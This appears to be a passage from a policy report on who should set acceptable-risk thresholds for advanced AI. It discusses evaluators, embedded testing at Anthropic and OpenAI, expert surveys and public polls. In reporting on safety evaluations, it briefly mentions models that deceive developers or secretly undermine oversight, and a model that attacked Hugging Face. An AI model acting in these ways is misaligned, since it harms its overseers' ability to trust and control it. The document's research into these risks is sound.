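Under the cost-ratio rule described earlier, someone who refuses to act until a danger is 90% likely is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. That could be reasonable for a ban on a useful product, but it is hard to defend when the danger is a catastrophe. People who ask for "more evidence" rarely say which ratio they have in mind.

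Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, and they accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. *Process* regulation governs how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register models, assess risks, report incidents and let outsiders check the results. It usually costs less and produces the missing evidence, so a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt it sooner. They list 15 such measures, none of which depends on a view about which AI risks are real.

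This is persuasive about information, but it leaves open what a government should do with it. None of the 15 measures requires anyone to state how much risk is acceptable. Such a duty would fit the process category well, since a law could require a company to write down its limit without dictating the number. Setting the number would be substantive regulation, for which the argument for waiting is stronger.

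The comparison with tobacco companies, which Casper and colleagues use at length, shows that an industry can misuse calls for evidence, but not that everyone who makes such calls is stalling. Bias can also work against the companies, because an evaluator whose funding and reputation depend on finding dangers has a reason to look for alarming results.

### Choosing the tests

The opposite worry is that evaluators will make policy without being asked to. They choose which dangers to test for and when to stop, and their wording can make the same number sound urgent or routine. Some also take part in policy debates. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests whether models deceive their developers, says in *Our Current Policy Positions* that evaluations alone are not enough to assure safety. METR has helped companies write the policies whose thresholds it now checks. This policy work draws on evaluators'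 expertise, but it makes it harder to present them as people who only measure.

A regulator could take over the choice of tests. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, examine how the EU might do so. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, and others at evaluation and research organisations including RAND, SaferAI, METR and Irregular, though they write in a personal capacity. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a regulator that orders a company to run a test has to show three things:

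1. The test is *suitable*, meaning that it provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the danger and scientifically rigorous.
2. It is *necessary*, meaning that no less burdensome test is equally informative.
3. It is *balanced*, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

Suppose four tests are available, and a suitable test must catch at least half of the dangerous models. The numbers are invented.

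| Test | Dangerous models it catches | Delay per model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 week |
| B | 80% | 4 weeks |
| C | 80% | 6 weeks |
| D | 90% | 12 weeks |

All four are suitable. C is unnecessary because B catches as many dangerous models with less delay. The choice between A, B and D depends on how the regulator weighs delay against catching more dangerous models. If 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, moving from A to B catches two more and adds 300 weeks of delay in total, or 150 weeks for each. Moving from B to D catches one more and adds 800 weeks. A regulator who would accept 200 weeks of delay to catch a dangerous model should require B, and one who would accept 1,000 should require D.

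Researchers can fill in the table with scientific evidence, but that evidence can't determine the 200 or the 1,000. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the final choice requires "a scientifically grounded normative judgment". They also find a normative judgement in the second step. Real tests differ in several ways at once, so someone has to decide whether a small difference in information matters enough to make two tests unequal.

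They suggest starting with cheap tests. In their example, a model first gets a simplified hacking test that points it to the vulnerable code. If the model clearly fails even with that help, it is unlikely to succeed against real systems, and testing can stop. If it passes, the regulator can require harder and more realistic tests until evaluators have "sufficient confidence" in their risk estimate.

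The confidence an evaluator needs depends on the risk threshold. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 100 takes much less testing than showing that it is below 1 in 10,000. If the regulator hasn't stated a limit, the evaluator effectively chooses one by deciding when to stop testing. Regulators can therefore use proportionality to justify the choice of test in public, but this works properly only if they have already stated the level of protection they want.

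### Reporting how the evidence led to a conclusion

Fuller reports would make it easier to notice when an evaluator has made a value judgement. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers how a company built and scored each test, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how people perform on the same questions.

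The most relevant items concern interpretation. The report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability and link its overall conclusion to the evidence. It should also state what would have proved the conclusion wrong, whether the company registered this in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they had notable disagreements.

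A company that sets a threshold for a dangerous ability also needs to say which score it applies to. In the standard's sample text, an invented model averages 47.3% under normal test conditions. With extra software to guide its work, more computing resources and the best of five answers, it averages 63.7%, and its best run reaches 81.9%. If the company had said that 60% would rule in a dangerous ability, the model would be below the line on the first figure and above it on the other two. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases, and note that a single dangerous answer can matter a great deal.

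The standard grades only reporting, so a company could follow it fully while running a poor test or accepting an enormous risk. The item on results that would rule abilities in or out ends with "if any", so a company that has set no such result can apparently say so. That disclosure would still be useful, because readers would know that the company settled on its conclusion after seeing the score.

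In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that they have considered all the important threats and drawn out the model's full abilities. A developer that couldn't justify them adequately would have to halt development. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a strict regulator might have to stop most advanced development. Although the rule looks like one about evidence, halting development under it is a decision about acceptable risk.

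### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, AI companies promised outside evaluators much better access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, these evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess whether models behave as intended. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

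In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research gives a good reason for evaluators to work inside the company. Outsiders have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the problem with the model that attacked Hugging Face, because that model was still in development. An embedded evaluator could also see whether a company's monitoring covers all of its internal work.

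Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a commercial partnership between the two companies, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. On the day of the new agreement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies, a condition Accenture doesn't seem to meet.

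In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. These terms look considerably better than those for the November reports, which McCandlish describes as separate from the embedded programme. But METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish.

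OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, on narrower terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says the lab's access is not "employee-like". Transluce will have six weeks from early December. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

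Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who point out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Apollo and Transluce can both tell the public how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, so readers should at least learn where the assessments have gaps.

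Each agreement also determines what the evaluators compare the company with:

| Evaluator | Main task | Standard it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Test models and safeguards | Anthropic's safety commitments, under the September mandate |
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Largely METR's own judgement |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Look for models that secretly undermine oversight | Four agreed safety claims |
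| METR at OpenAI | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR's own priorities, within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's alignment tests | The quality and coverage of those tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Mainly what helps OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims, which gives everyone a definite statement to test. One of the four claims at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and a single clear counterexample would refute it. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog, observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a check that was central to the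 September mandate.

Even an evaluator who did check this could report whether the company had kept its promises, but not whether they were strict enough. Suppose a company accepts a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and an embedded evaluator with perfect access estimates the chance at 1 in 200. The estimate is within the company's limit. An evaluator who thought the limit should be 1 in 10,000 could call the risk unacceptable, but she would then be applying a limit that no regulator or legislature had authorised her to set. She could avoid choosing between the two limits by reporting her estimate alongside the company's limit, provided the company had written one down and did not redact the estimate.

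## Surveys on who should set AI risk thresholds, and at what level

Evaluators have no authority to set a company's risk limit. Researchers have asked experts who should have that authority, and pollsters have asked the public related questions. Experts and the public both object to companies deciding alone, but hardly anyone has asked either group to put a number on the limit.

### The 2024 expert survey

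Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* as the first on the subject. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts, and 166 took part. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI policy experts and the rest to AI researchers outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them. The statements about who should set thresholds cover every kind of threshold, including capability thresholds.

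| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The least popular option in the survey was for companies alone to set risk thresholds. The second-least popular, in which companies set them for now and governments do so later, is close to the current arrangement, because the EU's code and California's law both let the developer choose the level. Koessler and colleagues favoured regulators, but the surveyed experts did not want governments to set thresholds alone either.

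Distrust of companies probably explains much of this. Participants strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). The statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold (1.56).

A panel would not remove the conflict of interest, though, because the panels in the statement include AI companies, along with governments, academics, civil society and the people affected. The statement doesn't specify who would choose the members or how they would settle disagreements, and a panel's fairness depends mostly on those details.

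Participants also rated whose input should count, placing academic and research institutions first (1.43), civil society second (1.28) and the public last (0.66). Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. Technical knowledge is needed to estimate how likely an attack is, but it doesn't help anyone decide how many deaths are acceptable. Nearly half of the participants worked in academia or civil society, so many were rating their own sector.

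### Where the experts were undecided

Almost a third of participants (32.2%) neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers. This was the largest neutral share for any statement, although the average response was mildly positive (0.62).

Participants had no clear favourite among the ways to justify a risk threshold. Surveys of expert opinion scored 0.63, thresholds from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Participants were neutral (−0.02) about using *revealed preferences*, the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. Hesitation is reasonable because drivers benefit from the trip and have some control over the danger, while people harmed by an AI model may never have used it. Few people would find it acceptable for AI to kill 40,000 Americans a year just because about that many die on the roads.

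The survey by Schuett and colleagues did not cover a more direct method, which is to ask the public how much risk it would accept. None of its 98 statements proposed a level of risk either, so it can't show whether these experts would prefer 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

Participants agreed that risk thresholds should inform the decision to deploy a model (1.22). On average, they were neutral (0.00) about whether unreliable estimates are a reason not to make the threshold a strict rule. An average of zero can mean that most people had no opinion or that agreement and disagreement balanced out.

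Participants disagreed by sector on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, a link that would help outsiders tell a change of values from a change of evidence. Those outside the private sector tended to agree (average 0.70), while those in it were neutral (−0.08). The difference is unlikely to be chance (95% interval 0.36 to 1.2). People in business may be less keen because they know how poor the estimates are, or because the link would constrain them. Only about 25 participants worked in the private sector, and some of those who agreed to be named came from firms such as PwC, so the private-sector average is not a reliable guide to what AI developers think.

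Participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey also strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), which the questionnaire defined as updating them periodically to match the state of the art. This makes sense for a capability threshold, which should change with the evidence. Schuett and colleagues give no average for the statement that risk thresholds should not change as AI becomes more capable, but it seems to have the least support of the five statements in their chart on how thresholds should develop. Someone could reject it because they think more capable models bring larger benefits that justify more risk, or because they think there will be more of these models and each should be safer. The ratings don't distinguish between these opposite views.

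Small changes in wording also seem to have affected the answers. Participants supported having a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a level below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). Between the two, they wanted companies to keep reducing the risk unless the cost was grossly disproportionate (0.90). Britain takes essentially this approach to nuclear power. Yet participants were neutral (0.02) about a statement that there should be two tiers, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risk. Some may have wanted more than two tiers, but a small difference between any two averages is weak evidence of a real difference in views.

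Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of the survey. They never asked whether thresholds are an appropriate way to govern AI, and asking 98 questions about thresholds may have implied that they are. Four participants complained that the format did not suit people who rejected its assumptions.

The sample also includes people who had already argued for thresholds. Schuett and Anderljung both co-wrote the paper by Koessler and colleagues, and Anderljung took part in the survey. So did Karnofsky, who was promoting if-then commitments at the time. The answers predate all the Anthropic and OpenAI release decisions described earlier, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

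### What pollsters have asked the public

Most recent polls ask whether people want regulation, not how much risk they would accept. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people judged hypothetical regulatory proposals. The proposals varied in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, relied on public or private oversight, and worked nationally or internationally. People generally preferred safety, public oversight and international rules. Because they had to consider several features at once, the experiment is more informative than a poll asking whether they like safety. But regulators with very different risk limits could all claim to put safety first.

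The same is true of AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a poll of 1,007 likely US voters in June. The institute, which works to reduce risks from AI, offered voters pairs of approaches to governing the most advanced systems:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
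| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

A striking number of voters would choose a ban over no regulation. But a mandatory standard could permit a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and a voter who chose "standards" might find one of those levels unacceptable.

An Australian survey came closer to asking for a level. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the answers of 933 people to the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. He paraphrases the questions, and three of the results concern acceptable risk:

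- 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

A majority would support even a 50-year delay. Noetel compares these answers with forecasts that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. He argues that even the lowest forecast is far more risk than the public will tolerate.

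The survey is good evidence that many Australians want a lot of caution. It is much harder to use it to set a limit.

### From a survey answer to a limit

A regulator could convert "as safe as flying" into a limit for AI in several ways. Noetel gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million, which comes to about 150 deaths a year worldwide. The examples below use invented figures for the number of uses and the size of the disasters.

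| Interpretation | Limit for AI |
|---|---|
| One death per 30 million uses, with 1 billion uses a day | About 12,000 deaths a year |
| As many deaths a year as commercial flying | 150 deaths a year |
| 150 expected deaths a year, all from a disaster that would kill 1 million people | A yearly chance of 1 in 6,700 |
| 150 expected deaths a year, all from a disaster that would kill 800 million people | A yearly chance of 1 in 5.3 million |

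Someone could hold any of these views and still be among the 94%. Noetel's claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying depends on a similar conversion. If he is comparing yearly deaths, the claim implies about 600,000 expected deaths a year (4,000 × 150). That figure averages a small chance of an enormous disaster over many years without one, and it depends on the disaster's death toll, which Noetel doesn't give.

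The answers about a 1% risk are also hard to interpret because his summary gives no time period, and respondents may have assumed different ones. A 1% chance every year is a limit of 1 in 100 a year, while a 1% chance spread over the 75 years to 2100 is about 1 in 7,500 a year.

It is unclear whether the aviation answer and the 1% answer conflict. If half of the respondents refused the 1% risk, up to half may have been willing to take it, and nearly all of them must also have asked for aviation-level safety. If they were thinking of a 1% chance over 75 years of a disaster that kills 1 million people, the risk is about 133 expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than in aviation, so their answers are consistent. If the disaster kills 800 million, the risk is about 107,000 expected deaths a year, roughly 700 times as many as in aviation, and their answers conflict.

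The definition of the harm affects forecasts just as much. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 4% a year. The figure is much higher than the forecasts Noetel quotes because the event is much smaller. A regulator who compared the public's 1% from one survey with the experts' 62% from the other would be comparing two different kinds of harm.

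Asking about a single level of risk reveals little about the limit people would accept, even if the question is perfectly worded. Someone who refuses a 1% risk might accept 0.1%, or 0.0001%, or nothing above zero. Few people have experience telling such probabilities apart, and some may notice only that there is a risk. Researchers could test this by giving randomly assigned groups different figures, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If the share who refused barely changed, the answers would be a poor basis for choosing between those limits, although they might reflect a sincere objection to taking any such risk.

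The question about delay is more useful because it involves a trade-off. In it, a ten-year delay lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, so 80% of respondents accepted about two years of delay per point. But people who support the delay have not necessarily accepted the remaining 0.5% risk. The question, as Noetel summarises it, also doesn't mention the downsides of delay, such as medical treatments arriving ten years later. People might answer differently after seeing those downsides in a consequence table.

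Experts have complained about similar questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regrets taking part in a survey of AI researchers because it asked about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Members of the public have even less knowledge to base an answer on. Someone who imagines a terrorist using a chatbot may give the same percentage as someone who imagines a robot uprising, but for unrelated reasons.

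### The democratic argument

If polls can't set a risk threshold, someone still has to choose it. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) examines how the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act distributed such choices. It focuses mainly on harm to fundamental rights and to values such as fairness and the common good, where people disagree even about what counts as harm.

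Their argument starts from the need to prevent these harms. A right to compensation is not enough, because someone whom an automated system treats unfairly may never find out, or may be unable to prove it. Prevention requires definite criteria that developers can design for and regulators can check. But rights can reasonably be interpreted in several ways, so someone has to choose among the interpretations.

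Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the required experience. A hiring system picks exactly those 80 people. The system is fair if fairness means applying the same standard to everyone, but not if it means selecting men and women at equal rates. A company that tests the system and reports "no unfair bias" has already chosen the first definition.

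Orwat and colleagues list several such choices, including how to combine and measure risks, how to resolve conflicts between values, and what level of risk is acceptable. The proposed Act spread these choices among different actors, for example by letting most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Orwat and colleagues warn that this could leave the choices without democratic legitimacy, and they call for political as well as scientific debate. Their argument implies that elected lawmakers should settle the most important value judgements before handing tasks to companies, standards bodies or regulators.

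The argument also applies to catastrophic risks, though not completely. A death is much easier to define than a violation of dignity, so there is less to interpret, but someone still has to choose an acceptable number of deaths.

One objection to legislatures setting thresholds is that they lack the time and expertise. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT came out before it became law in 2024. Lawmakers could not have written sensible capability thresholds for models that did not exist when they started, and they cannot reconvene for each new release.

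This objection is strong for capability thresholds but weaker for risk thresholds. A law could say that no developer may add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an event that kills over 1,000 people, and leave a regulator to work out which abilities and safeguards that implies. Lawmakers would not need to understand software exploits to vote on it, and the limit would not go out of date with each new model. They would need to know roughly what would be lost under a limit ten times stricter or looser, which experts could estimate.

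Lawmakers may not be willing to set these thresholds, since a vague standard spares them from voting for an acceptable number of deaths. The US Congress left "adequate protection" from nuclear plants undefined, and regulators took 32 years to adopt numerical goals.

A stakeholder panel of the kind the experts favoured could propose a few limits and explain the consequences of each, and the legislature would make the final choice. The law could also let the regulator tighten the limit quickly but require a new vote to loosen it. This would make it harder for companies to get the limit relaxed just before a release, but a limit the regulator had made too strict could take years to correct.
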